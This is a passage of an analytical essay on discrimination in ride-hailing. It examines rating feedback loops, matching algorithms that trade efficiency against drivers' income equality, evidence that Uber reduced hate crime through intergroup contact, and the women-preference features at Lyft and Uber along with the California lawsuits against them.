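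Monachou and Ashlagi propose a remedy called directed matching. The platform tracks how often each rider refuses minority drivers and updates the odds that she is biased. Suppose a fifth of riders are biased and refuse half of all minority drivers, while other riders refuse a tenth. Each refusal then multiplies the odds by five, and after three in a row the rider is about 97 per cent likely to be biased. The platform then matches her with majority drivers and sends minority drivers to riders it has identified as fair. In the model, minority drivers gain and majority drivers lose nothing. Becker thought workers might sort themselves in a similar way by avoiding prejudiced employers.

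Identifying biased riders would be much harder with real refusal rates. If biased riders refused 10 per cent of minority drivers and others refused 5 per cent, a rider who refused three in a row would be only two-thirds likely to be biased, and such runs would be rare. The result also assumes equal numbers of riders and drivers, and Monachou and Ashlagi do not work out whether riders end up worse off. A company that matched riders this way would be sorting rides by race on purpose, and riders would wait longer whenever it passed over the nearest driver because of race.

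### A gap that grows without prejudice

Ratings can produce inequality even if everyone starts out fair. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019, marked as preliminary) models buyers who choose among sellers from two equally good groups. Each seller has a good or bad rating, but sellers' quality changes, so some ratings are out of date. Each sale is a chance to correct a wrong rating.

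Suppose buyers happen to pay more attention to well-rated sellers in group 1. Those sellers make more sales, so the market finds the bad ones sooner and downgrades them. From the equations in the paper, the share of well-rated sellers who really are good is

(δ + ψα) / (2δ + ψα),

where δ is how often quality changes, ψ is how often these sellers make a sale, and α is the chance that a sale corrects a wrong rating. If quality changes once a year on average and α is one-half, the share is 75 per cent for sellers with four sales a year and 90 per cent for sellers with 16. A good rating now means more in group 1 than in group 2, which gives buyers a sound reason to keep favouring group 1.

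The same thing doesn't happen with badly rated sellers. When buyers give them more attention, the good ones are identified and upgraded, so the rest look worse and buyers lose interest. The unequal outcome also arises only if buyers can find sellers easily and sales correct ratings at a moderate rate.

This loop depends on buyers deciding whom to try. When software sends the nearest car, riders can't favor drivers from one group, and drivers from both groups get tried as often as their location allows. Che and colleagues' model is therefore a reason to expect less discrimination when riders can't choose, at least if the company treats equal ratings the same for both groups.

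### Sending riders the driver they will accept

Matching software designed to avoid cancellations could favour some drivers. Xu and Xu (2020), in *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare*, modelled riders who may cancel when they see which driver the app has assigned. In their model, each type of rider accepts each type of driver with a fixed probability, which the company can estimate from its records. When riders are scarce, the company makes the most money by assigning them the drivers they are most likely to accept, so unpopular drivers get less work.

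Suppose two drivers, Ahmed and Tom, wait in the same place. Riders always accept Tom but accept Ahmed only 80 per cent of the time. Ninety requests arrive one after another, and both drivers are free for each. A rider who cancels leaves the app.

| How the app assigns requests | Tom's rides | Ahmed's rides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Tom | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 45 to each | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| 40 to Tom, 50 to Ahmed | 40 | 40 | 80 |

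Ahmed loses all his work under the most efficient rule, even though only a fifth of riders are reluctant to ride with him. The four-fifths who would have accepted him are never matched with him. Equal pay reduces the company's total by ten rides.

The company loses those rides only if riders leave after they cancel. If they accept the other driver instead, an even split of first offers gives Tom 54 rides and Ahmed 36, and nine riders wait a little longer. Xu and Xu's model includes this patience as a limit on how many failed matches a rider will tolerate.

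Xu and Xu measured fairness by the number of rides per driver in the worst-off group. They proved that if an algorithm guarantees some fraction of the highest possible profit and some fraction of the highest possible fairness in every situation, the two fractions can't add up to more than one. Their solution follows a profit-maximising plan for a chosen share of requests and a fairness-maximising plan for the rest.

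The test of the model provides little evidence about real discrimination. Xu and Xu used records of New York taxi trips from 2013, but the records don't give anyone's race, so they assigned it at random and made up the acceptance rates. They had riders accept drivers 80 per cent of the time when both belonged to the advantaged group, 65 per cent when both belonged to the disadvantaged group, and 55 per cent in mixed pairs. Xu and Xu also cite a news report that Black drivers earned $13.96 an hour, compared with $16.08 for other drivers. They attribute part of such gaps to riders who cancel, but don't measure how large that part is.

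Acceptance rates in the model never change, so the software magnifies the bias once and it doesn't grow over time. A real system that kept learning from its own records could be worse. If it stopped sending riders to Ahmed, it would collect no new data about him and could never detect that riders had become more willing to accept him.

Uber's public description of its matching doesn't mention predicting which drivers a rider will reject. But Uber advertises matching priority to well-rated drivers in Costa Rica, so biased ratings could start a feedback loop. Nobody has published how much work this priority shifts from one driver to another.

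### The case for contact

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport, quoted in Tufts University's *Intergroup contact*, proposed that contact between a majority and a minority can reduce prejudice if the two groups meet with equal status and pursue common goals. He added that support from law, custom or the local atmosphere greatly strengthens the effect, provided the contact leads people to see their common interests and common humanity.

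Qiu, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Leading the horse to water?*, tested whether Uber had this effect using FBI statistics on hate crimes motivated by race, religion or sexual orientation. Texas McCombs' *Hail a Ride, Cut Hate Crime*, a summary from one researcher's university, reports that Uber operated in 763 of the metropolitan counties they studied, across 46 states, and mostly arrived between 2014 and 2017.

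Uber reached different counties at different times, so Qiu and colleagues could compare changes in counties that had Uber with changes in counties that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if racial hate crimes fell from 100 to 90 in counties where Uber had launched, and from 100 to 95 over the same months in counties still without it, they would attribute the extra fall of five to Uber.

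Racial hate crimes fell by 5.75 per cent on average after Uber arrived, or about one fewer a year in a county that had 20. The drop was clearest in counties with diverse populations and many middle-income residents, who use ride-hailing most. Uber had little or no effect on hate crimes over religion or sexual orientation. Andrew Whinston, one of the researchers, suggests this is because people can recognise someone of another race more easily than someone of another religion or sexual orientation.

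In *Connected in the Ride*, a summary of a talk about the research, Qiao attributes the fall in hate crimes to contact between riders and drivers from different groups, which helps them understand each other and makes them less prejudiced. A rough calculation suggests that an effect of this size is possible. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve, and only people more than three standard deviations above the average commit hate crimes. If rides made everyone less hostile by a tenth of a standard deviation, 28 per cent fewer people would remain above that line. If only a fifth of people changed this much, the fall would be about 5.7 per cent. But the calculation makes the strong assumption that people who might commit hate crimes take rides and respond to them like everyone else.

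### Other reasons hate crime might fall

Uber did more in these counties than pair strangers. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of ride-sharing* (2024) quotes a study estimating that Uber's arrival lowered a city's unemployment rate by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. People with more work may have less time or inclination to attack others.

The population may have changed as well. *Transportation Technology and Gentrification* (2024) found that renters moved away in much greater numbers after Uber and Lyft entered an area, while homeowners stayed. If the renters who left a county included many likely victims or attackers, hate crime there could fall even if nobody's attitude improved. A ride home also keeps people off the street late at night, when they may be easier targets.

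These explanations fit the results for other hate crimes less well. A safer way home should also protect gay people, but Qiu and colleagues found no clear effect on crimes against them. This is some evidence for the contact explanation, but these crimes are rarer, so a small fall would be harder to detect.

Zago (2026), in *Ride-Sharing and Public Safety*, applied a similar method to all 645 municipalities in the Brazilian state of São Paulo and found that UberX had mixed effects on crime and traffic safety. The study covers crime in general, so it doesn't contradict the American result, but it shows that a new ride service can affect crime in several ways at once.

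### What riders and drivers say about their attitudes

Qiu and colleagues also surveyed 500 Uber drivers and 1,003 passengers. Seventy per cent of drivers and 43 per cent of passengers said they talked "very often" during rides. Seventy-four per cent of drivers and 44 per cent of passengers said these conversations had improved their attitude towards people of other races.

People are poor judges of how their own attitudes have changed, and few want to tell a researcher that they have become more racist. The survey didn't measure attitudes before people started using Uber, so it can't confirm that they improved. Still, it makes the contact explanation more plausible than the crime figures alone do.

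Conversation was much rarer in Melbourne, where it took place on 16 per cent of African testers' rides, 9.3 per cent of East Asian testers' and 1.3 per cent of white testers'. The testers had instructions not to start conversations, so these figures mostly reflect how often drivers did. A ride without conversation involves little contact between driver and rider.

Prejudiced people may also avoid some of the contact. *Rider-to-rider discriminatory attitudes and ridesharing behavior* (Moody, Middleton and Zhao, 2019) surveyed 2,041 Uber and Lyft users about pooled rides, which are shared with other passengers. Prejudice about race and class was not significantly linked to whether someone had ever taken a pooled ride. But more prejudiced people were less satisfied with pooled rides if they had taken one, and less willing to try one if they hadn't. If a later survey found less prejudice among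 regular users of pooled rides, the reason might be only that prejudiced people had stopped sharing. Contact is harder to avoid on ordinary rides, because almost every ride has a driver the rider didn't choose.

### Does a paid ride meet Allport's conditions?

A rider and driver do not have equal status. The rider pays, and a low rating from her can contribute to the driver losing the job, whereas the Melbourne drivers thought a low rating had little effect on riders. Three of them felt that riders looked down on them, and two hid their work from people such as the parents of their children's friends. The rider and driver both want to arrive safely, but they hardly have to cooperate to do so. Uber's rules support equal treatment, though drivers who reported riders often got only an automated reply.

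Ratings may also distort what drivers and riders learn about each other. A driver who fears a bad rating stays polite to a rude passenger, so the passenger leaves with a good impression of a driver who disliked the ride. To avoid questions about terrorism, some Muslim drivers in Melbourne told riders that they came from Egypt or Turkey. A rider who enjoys talking to one of these drivers won't think any better of the driver's actual home country.

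Yet eight of the 20 drivers counted meeting people or practising English among the benefits of the job. In the American survey, drivers were also more likely than passengers to report better attitudes, perhaps because they meet far more people.

Some contact is openly hostile. In a survey for the Strategic Organizing Center's *Driving Danger* (2023), two-thirds of drivers said that someone had threatened, harassed or assaulted them in the past year. The centre, a coalition of unions, recruited 906 drivers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to its *Driving Danger in Illinois*, so drivers with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. The two-thirds would include a driver who met one violent passenger in 1,500 rides that year, though he may remember that ride best.

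Missing some of Allport's conditions may matter less than it seems. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) combined 41 experiments whose researchers had announced their main measure in advance, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. Contact improved outcomes by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and face-to-face programmes that met all of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest. *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the experiments covered nearly 40,000 people and that the effects were consistently positive but small.

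That is the best reason to expect random pairing to help a little, although an organised programme may involve much more contact than a short ride. Evidence on lasting effects is also thin. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* covers a review of hundreds of contact studies. Only 27 of them were experiments that measured results at least a day after the contact began, and just 11 of those concerned race or ethnicity.

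Ride-hailing could supply better evidence, because two neighbours who request cars at the same hour get different drivers largely by luck. Researchers could survey new riders, then check a year later whether those who happened to meet more drivers from other groups had become less prejudiced. The hate-crime study compares places with and without Uber, so it can't show whether an app that let riders choose would have done as well. Such an app would probably produce fewer mixed rides, judging by BlaBlaCar's passengers. Directed matching would too, and it would take minority drivers away from the most prejudiced riders.

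Minority drivers would bear the burden of changing those minds. *The contact hypothesis*, a critical review of the research, warns that friendly contact may also make disadvantaged people less likely to recognize injustice and less willing to act together against it. Several Melbourne drivers first said they had experienced little or no racism, then described passengers who had treated them with distrust or contempt because of where the drivers came from.

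## What happens when riders and drivers may choose by gender?

In 2023, Lyft began letting women in the United States ask to be matched with other women, and Uber later did the same. This restores some of the choice that automatic assignment removed. If the lack of choice makes bias worse, these features should reduce it, but they could also disadvantage the men whom some women now avoid. Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies.

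### A preference without a guarantee

Lyft launched Women+ Connect in September 2023 in five cities, including Chicago and San Francisco. Women and nonbinary riders and drivers can turn on a preference, and Lyft then prioritises matches between them. Lyft (2023) called it "a preference feature, not a guarantee", and drivers who use it are still matched with men when no women or nonbinary riders are nearby. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lyft to match women riders to women drivers in safety feature* (2023), the company picked cities with a favourable ratio of women drivers to women riders, in states that put gender on driving licences. The feature went nationwide in February 2024.

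Uber's version, Women Preferences, began in Saudi Arabia in 2019, after the country gave women the right to drive. Irving (2025), in *Coming Soon*, announced the first American pilots, in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Detroit, and Uber extended the feature across the United States in March 2026. According to Uber, women drivers could then ask for women riders in more than 40 countries, but riders could ask for women drivers in only seven. Canadian riders got a similar option in November, according to MobileSyrup's *Uber Canada adds women driver preference, other safety features* (2026).

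A woman using Uber can request a woman driver for an immediate ride, book one up to 90 days ahead, or set a standing preference that raises her chances of getting one on ordinary rides. Women drivers can switch their own preference on and off as often as they like. Uber's *Rides designed for women, by women* says that none of these options guarantees a match, and that the fare may differ if the nearest woman driver is farther away.

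Uber takes drivers' gender from their government ID but tries to work out riders' gender from their first names. Riders can use the settings to correct a mistake. Such mistakes may affect some groups more than others, as they did when Berasategui Mugica classified BlaBlaCar users mainly by name.

A driver can also cancel at pickup and give the reason "I expected a woman rider". This protects her from men who use a woman's account, but a woman the driver mistakes for a man could lose her ride. Nonbinary people can use Lyft's feature but not Uber's, which requires an account with the gender set to "Woman". Uber makes an exception for teenagers, who can request a woman driver whatever their gender.

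### How long is the wait for a woman driver?

Women make up about one in five Uber drivers in the United States, according to Axios' *Uber expands women-only ride option nationwide* (2026). A rider who insists on a woman is therefore choosing from about a fifth of the cars. In a hypothetical city where free cars stand at random points, the average distance to the nearest one is

1 / (2√d),

where d is the number of free cars per square kilometre. Dividing d by five multiplies the distance by √5, or about 2.2. If the nearest car is four minutes away on average, the nearest woman driver is about nine minutes away.

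Uber expected a longer wait when it introduced the option in Paris, with riders waiting an average of 15 minutes for a woman driver, compared with four minutes for a standard ride, according to Fortune's *Uber and Bolt roll out women-only services in Paris* (2024). By the same formula, women would have been driving about one in 14 of the available cars.

Uber told Axios that waits in the American pilots were "not very different" from those for standard rides, but it declined to give figures. Its average may leave out the longest waits, because a woman who sees an estimate of 15 minutes can switch to an ordinary ride, and her request then no longer counts as a wait for a woman driver.

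There are also too few women drivers to serve every woman who might want one. Suppose women take 50 of every 100 trips, a fifth of drivers are women, and all drivers make the same number of trips. Women drivers can then make 20 of the trips, so even if they carry only women, men will drive women on the other 30.

Lyft's early results are consistent with a modest change. Lyft said that riders who opted in had about 60 per cent more rides with women or nonbinary drivers during the first six weeks. Women made up 23 per cent of its drivers at the time. If these riders had previously had a woman driver on 23 per cent of their trips, a 60 per cent increase would have raised that share to about 37 per cent, and most of their drivers would still have been men. Lyft did not say what it compared these riders with, and they may have taken more rides overall.

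### Do more women drive, and do they earn more?

Many women drivers want Lyft's Women+ Connect feature. By February 2024, 67 per cent of eligible drivers had opted in, and riders had completed nearly 7 million rides with it, according to Lyft (2024). Some of those rides would have paired two women anyway, so the total doesn't show how many pairings the feature changed. Neither does Uber's worldwide count, which reached 230 million by March 2026.

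Both companies hope that the features will attract more women drivers. In 2015, about 14 per cent of Uber's 160,000 American drivers were women, and the company promised to sign up a million women worldwide by 2020, according to Fortune's *Under-fire Uber pledges to enlist 1 million female drivers by 2020* (2015). Most of the growth in the share since then came before Uber offered the feature in the United States, as it was already about 23 per cent according to a 2024 Uber report. Uber told Axios in 2026 that it had no data to share on whether the pilots had helped it recruit or keep women drivers.

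In their announcements, the companies don't compare women's earnings before and after the change. Lyft quotes a driver in Phoenix who now works more at night, which could raise her income if nights pay well. Other women could earn less. Uber acknowledges that drivers who ask for women riders may get fewer trips.

Whether women drivers gain or lose work depends on who uses the feature. Suppose 20 women and 80 men are driving, and riders make 500 requests, half of them from women. Drivers have time to spare, so every rider gets a car. If women riders use their preference, 100 of their 250 requests go to women drivers. If women drivers use theirs, they accept no requests from men. All other requests spread evenly among the drivers willing to take them.

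| Who uses the preference | Rides per woman driver | Rides per male driver |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 |
| Women riders | 9 | 4 |
| Women drivers | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Both | 6.5 | 4.6 |

Male drivers lose a fifth of their rides when only riders choose, but they gain rides when only drivers choose. If there were enough requests to keep every driver busy all the time, the preferences would change who rode with whom but not how many rides each driver got. The example also leaves out women who start using the app because of the feature, and some of their rides would go to men.

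### The case for safety

Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, told the Los Angeles Times that women drivers liked the flexible work but did not always feel comfortable late at night, or on Saturdays "when things get a little rowdy". Their wish for women riders therefore comes partly from a fear of drunk or violent men, which also affects when they are willing to work.

Uber's safety reports recorded 5,981 sexual assaults on American rides in 2017 and 2018 and 2,717 in 2021 and 2022, according to AP's *Uber's women-only option goes nationwide in the US*. The fall probably overstates the improvement, because people took fewer rides during the pandemic. Knowledge at Wharton, citing The New York Times, gives a figure of more than 400,000 trips with reports of sexual assault or misconduct from 2017 to 2022, which includes less serious behaviour.

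Uber puts the rate of serious assaults in 2021 and 2022 at 0.0001 per cent of trips, or about one in a million. At that rate, someone who takes 100 rides a year has about a one in 10,000 chance that one of them will lead to such a report, and a driver who gives 3,000 rides a year has about a one in 330 chance. These figures include assaults on both drivers and riders, but many victims never report an assault. The risk is surely higher for women at night. But drivers spend far more time with strangers than riders do, which may help explain why so many women drivers opted in.

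Matching women with women should prevent some assaults, since it keeps them out of cars with men they don't know. But neither company's announcements compare assault rates with and without the feature, so the size of the effect is unknown. Safety is also a concern for men. Lindsey Cameron, a management professor who worked as a driver for her research, told Knowledge at Wharton that men had described assaults by both men and women.

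### The men who lose rides

The objection is that nearly all the men whom women avoid are harmless. Andre Almond had driven more than 3,300 trips for Uber with an average rating of 4.98, and Hans Ruud had driven more than 13,700 with a rating of 5. Both sued Uber in November 2025, and Consovoy McCarthy's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Unruh Civil Rights Act* (2025), filed on their behalf, argues that the feature costs men work and reinforces the stereotype that men are more dangerous than women.

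Men commit most sexual assaults, so the stereotype has some basis, but that does not make it fair to Almond. A woman who avoids him because most attackers are men practises statistical discrimination. His record should be better evidence of the risk he poses than his sex is, yet he cannot get onto the list of drivers she can choose from, however high his rating.

Men lose less work than the complaint alleges. According to the complaint, women drivers have access to all passengers, while men, who are four-fifths of drivers, have access to only half. That would be true only if every woman rider got a woman driver, which is impossible when women are a fifth of drivers. In the hypothetical example, men lost at most a fifth of their rides, and only when drivers had time to spare.

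von Spakovsky and Perry (2025), in *Uber’s New “Women Preferences” Program Violates Civil Rights Law*, compare women who decline male riders to the taxi drivers who drove past Black people. Both groups of drivers refuse individuals because of what they believe about a group. But the cost to the person refused is very different. Most taxis in the Seattle experiment passed Black testers, whereas a man whom every woman driver avoided would still have four-fifths of the cars. By the formula for waiting times, his average wait would rise by about 12 per cent, from four minutes to about four and a half.

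### The lawsuits in California

Almond and Ruud sued under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a California law that entitles everyone to full and equal services from businesses "no matter what their sex, race, color, religion" or several other traits. Other drivers filed a nearly identical case against Lyft, according to Courthouse News' *Ride-hailing companies sued over gender preference programs*. Both suits were proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

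The act allows at least $4,000 for each offence, even if the victim lost no money. The complaint against Uber suggested that the class might include more than 80,000 men, so the company could have owed at least $320 million. The men could also show unequal treatment more easily than Thomas Liu, who had to prove that ratings hurt minority drivers more, because Uber itself advertised that it treated men and women differently.

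California's courts have read the act strictly. In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), the state's supreme court held that businesses could not offer discounts only to women. In *Angelucci*, a later case about a club's Ladies' Day, it held that men could sue even if they had never asked for the women's price. Uber argued that its feature, unlike a car wash discount, served a strong public interest in safety.

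Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that the act may allow a company to treat men and women differently if it has a compelling reason that the law recognises (*Men Suing Uber, Lyft Over Women's Safety Feature Bet on Novel Claim*, 2026). A court would then ask whether a less restrictive measure could protect women just as well. Elizabeth Tippett, a law professor, suggested background checks and better complaint systems. Uber already checked drivers' backgrounds, and women were still suing over assaults, so the company could argue that these measures were not enough.

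Uber has since introduced an alternative to matching by sex that lets riders request drivers who record their trips, and men with cameras can qualify. Chen (2026), in *Uber now lets riders request drivers who are recording their trips*, reported that the option was starting in Baltimore, Raleigh, Indianapolis and St Louis. If recording deters assaults about as well as matching by sex does, Uber will find it harder to argue that it needs to exclude men. But a camera helps less if a rider fears what a driver who knows where she lives might do after the trip.

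California's Proposition 22 gave drivers some protection from discrimination under the Unruh Act. Tippett noted that this protection covers refusing to contract with drivers, ending their contracts and deactivating them, but not every kind of discrimination. Uber could argue that it had done none of these things to Almond, who was still driving. He could answer that withholding rides amounts to refusing to contract with him.

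Uber also faced the opposite accusation from some women who sued over assaults. They said the company knew that matching women with women would make them safer but had failed to do it. According to the drivers' complaint, evidence at one assault trial showed that Uber had delayed the feature in the United States because of the legal risk. Sara Lewenstein, an employment lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that she did not think both groups of plaintiffs could be right. They could both be partly right if a court found that Uber should have done more to protect women but should have used cameras instead of gender.

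No court answered these questions in the drivers' cases. Uber asked the court to send its case to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial, because the drivers had agreed to this when they joined the app. In May 2026 Judge Jeffrey Ross of San Francisco Superior Court granted both companies' requests. The drivers said this left them unable to seek compensation for the whole class and asked him to dismiss the suits. He did so without prejudice, which means the dismissal does not stop them from bringing the claims again, according to Daily Journal's *Uber, Lyft male discrimination proposed class actions dismissed* (2026).

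*Uber and Lyft defeat male drivers' reverse discrimination class action* (Gilbert, 2026) reports a dismissal based on where the drivers had to bring their claims. The dismissal did not settle whether the features are legal, though the headline makes it sound like a ruling in their favour. The companies avoided a large payout, and no appeal appears to have followed.

Male riders filed a separate proposed class action against Uber in a California court on 6 April 2026 (Kim, 2026, *Uber's Safety Program For Women Biased, Male Riders Say*). No ruling in that case has come to light either. Uber says nothing changes for men, who can still ride with drivers of both sexes. Men could wait longer if many women drivers stop accepting them, but a delay of half a minute is a small harm. The riders may do better to argue that unequal treatment is wrong in itself, since the Unruh Act doesn't require them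 to show a loss.

### Why a preference for race would face different law

An app that let white riders ask for white drivers would face much stronger legal objections. Title VII, the federal law that Liu relied on, lets employers choose workers by sex, religion or national origin if this is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning one the business reasonably needs to operate normally. Congress deliberately left race out of this exception, according to Flake (2023).

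The exception is narrow even for sex. Kapczynski (2003) explains that an employer needs a factual basis for its rule, and the usual test is whether all or nearly all members of the excluded sex could not do the job safely and efficiently. Uber could not say that about male drivers, because most of them carry women every day without harming them.

Courts make allowances for privacy. In *Providers must tread carefully if patient objects to caregiver*, the legal scholar Paul-Emile explains that an airline can't hire only women as flight attendants because male passengers like them, but a hospital may assign women to help female patients undress or wash. A car ride falls somewhere between these cases, since the rider doesn't have to undress but is alone with the driver, and her reason for choosing a woman is usually more than a matter of taste.

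Courts have refused to extend this allowance to race. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), a nursing home had agreed to keep Black staff away from a resident who did not want them. The home compared this to respecting a patient's wish for a carer of the same sex. According to Mondaq, a federal appeals court rejected the comparison and held that an employer may not discriminate by race to satisfy its customers' prejudices. Jacobs (2010) describes the rule on racial preferences as well settled, while courts are more divided about preferences for one sex.

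Patients of colour benefit from having doctors of their own race, so Flake proposes changing the law to make an exception that would sometimes let medical providers with too few such doctors consider race when hiring. The proposal depends on benefits to patients' health, and a ten-minute ride has no similar benefit.

Title VII may not cover drivers, but other federal laws also treat race and sex differently. Title II of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in places such as hotels and restaurants but does not cover sex, as von Spakovsky and Perry acknowledge. An 1866 law bans racial discrimination in contracts, including those with people who are not employees, and it does not cover sex either. Drivers who lost work to a racial preference could therefore have a federal claim that Almond and Ruud did not have.

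California's Unruh Act, by contrast, lists both race and sex, so the legal difference between letting riders choose by gender and letting them choose by race would come from the company's justification. A judge might accept that women need protection from assault, but would be very unlikely to accept that white riders need protection from Black drivers.

### Fear, likeness and the return of choice

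Homophily is only part of what women want from these features. Lyft's announcements mention camaraderie, and one driver speaks of "girl code" with her women passengers. But Uber also lets teenage boys request women drivers, which fits a belief that women are safer better than a wish to pair people who are alike. On BlaBlaCar, male drivers also preferred to carry women. If men avoid other men too, the preference looks more like a shared judgement about risk than a liking for one's own group.

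Lyft's drivers keep the feature on 99 per cent of the time, by day as well as at night. They lose little by leaving it on, because they are still matched with men when no women are nearby. Their constant use therefore does not rule out fear as the reason, even though the danger is greater late on a Saturday.

For women drivers, the features work much as Becker's theory predicts. Women are a fifth of drivers and half of riders, so women drivers can avoid the men they distrust and still find enough riders. They might also get better ratings. In Greenwood and colleagues' experiment, the extra penalty for women after a bad ride seemed to come mostly from white men, and a driver who carries only women would avoid it.

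Women riders are less able to do the same because there are too few women drivers. In the BlaBlaCar simulations, women were worse off when the platform removed that choice. The new features can restore only part of the benefit of choosing, and women who don't ask for a woman driver may now get one less often.

The features shift some of the burden to male drivers, who lose rides when business is slow. But they may also address a harm that the argument about low ratings leaves out. A woman who is afraid of male drivers can stop using the app without ever canceling a ride or leaving a one-star rating. A Lyft rider in Texas apparently did so before Women+ Connect. She told the company that she was "back using Lyft again because I feel safe".

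Uber's recorded rides could help show whether women choose rides with other women for safety or because they prefer people like themselves. If women choose recorded rides with men about as readily as rides with women, at similar prices and waits, they were probably looking for safety. If they still choose women, either the camera does not reassure them or they want a woman's company for reasons other than safety, and Uber would have to ask them to find out which.
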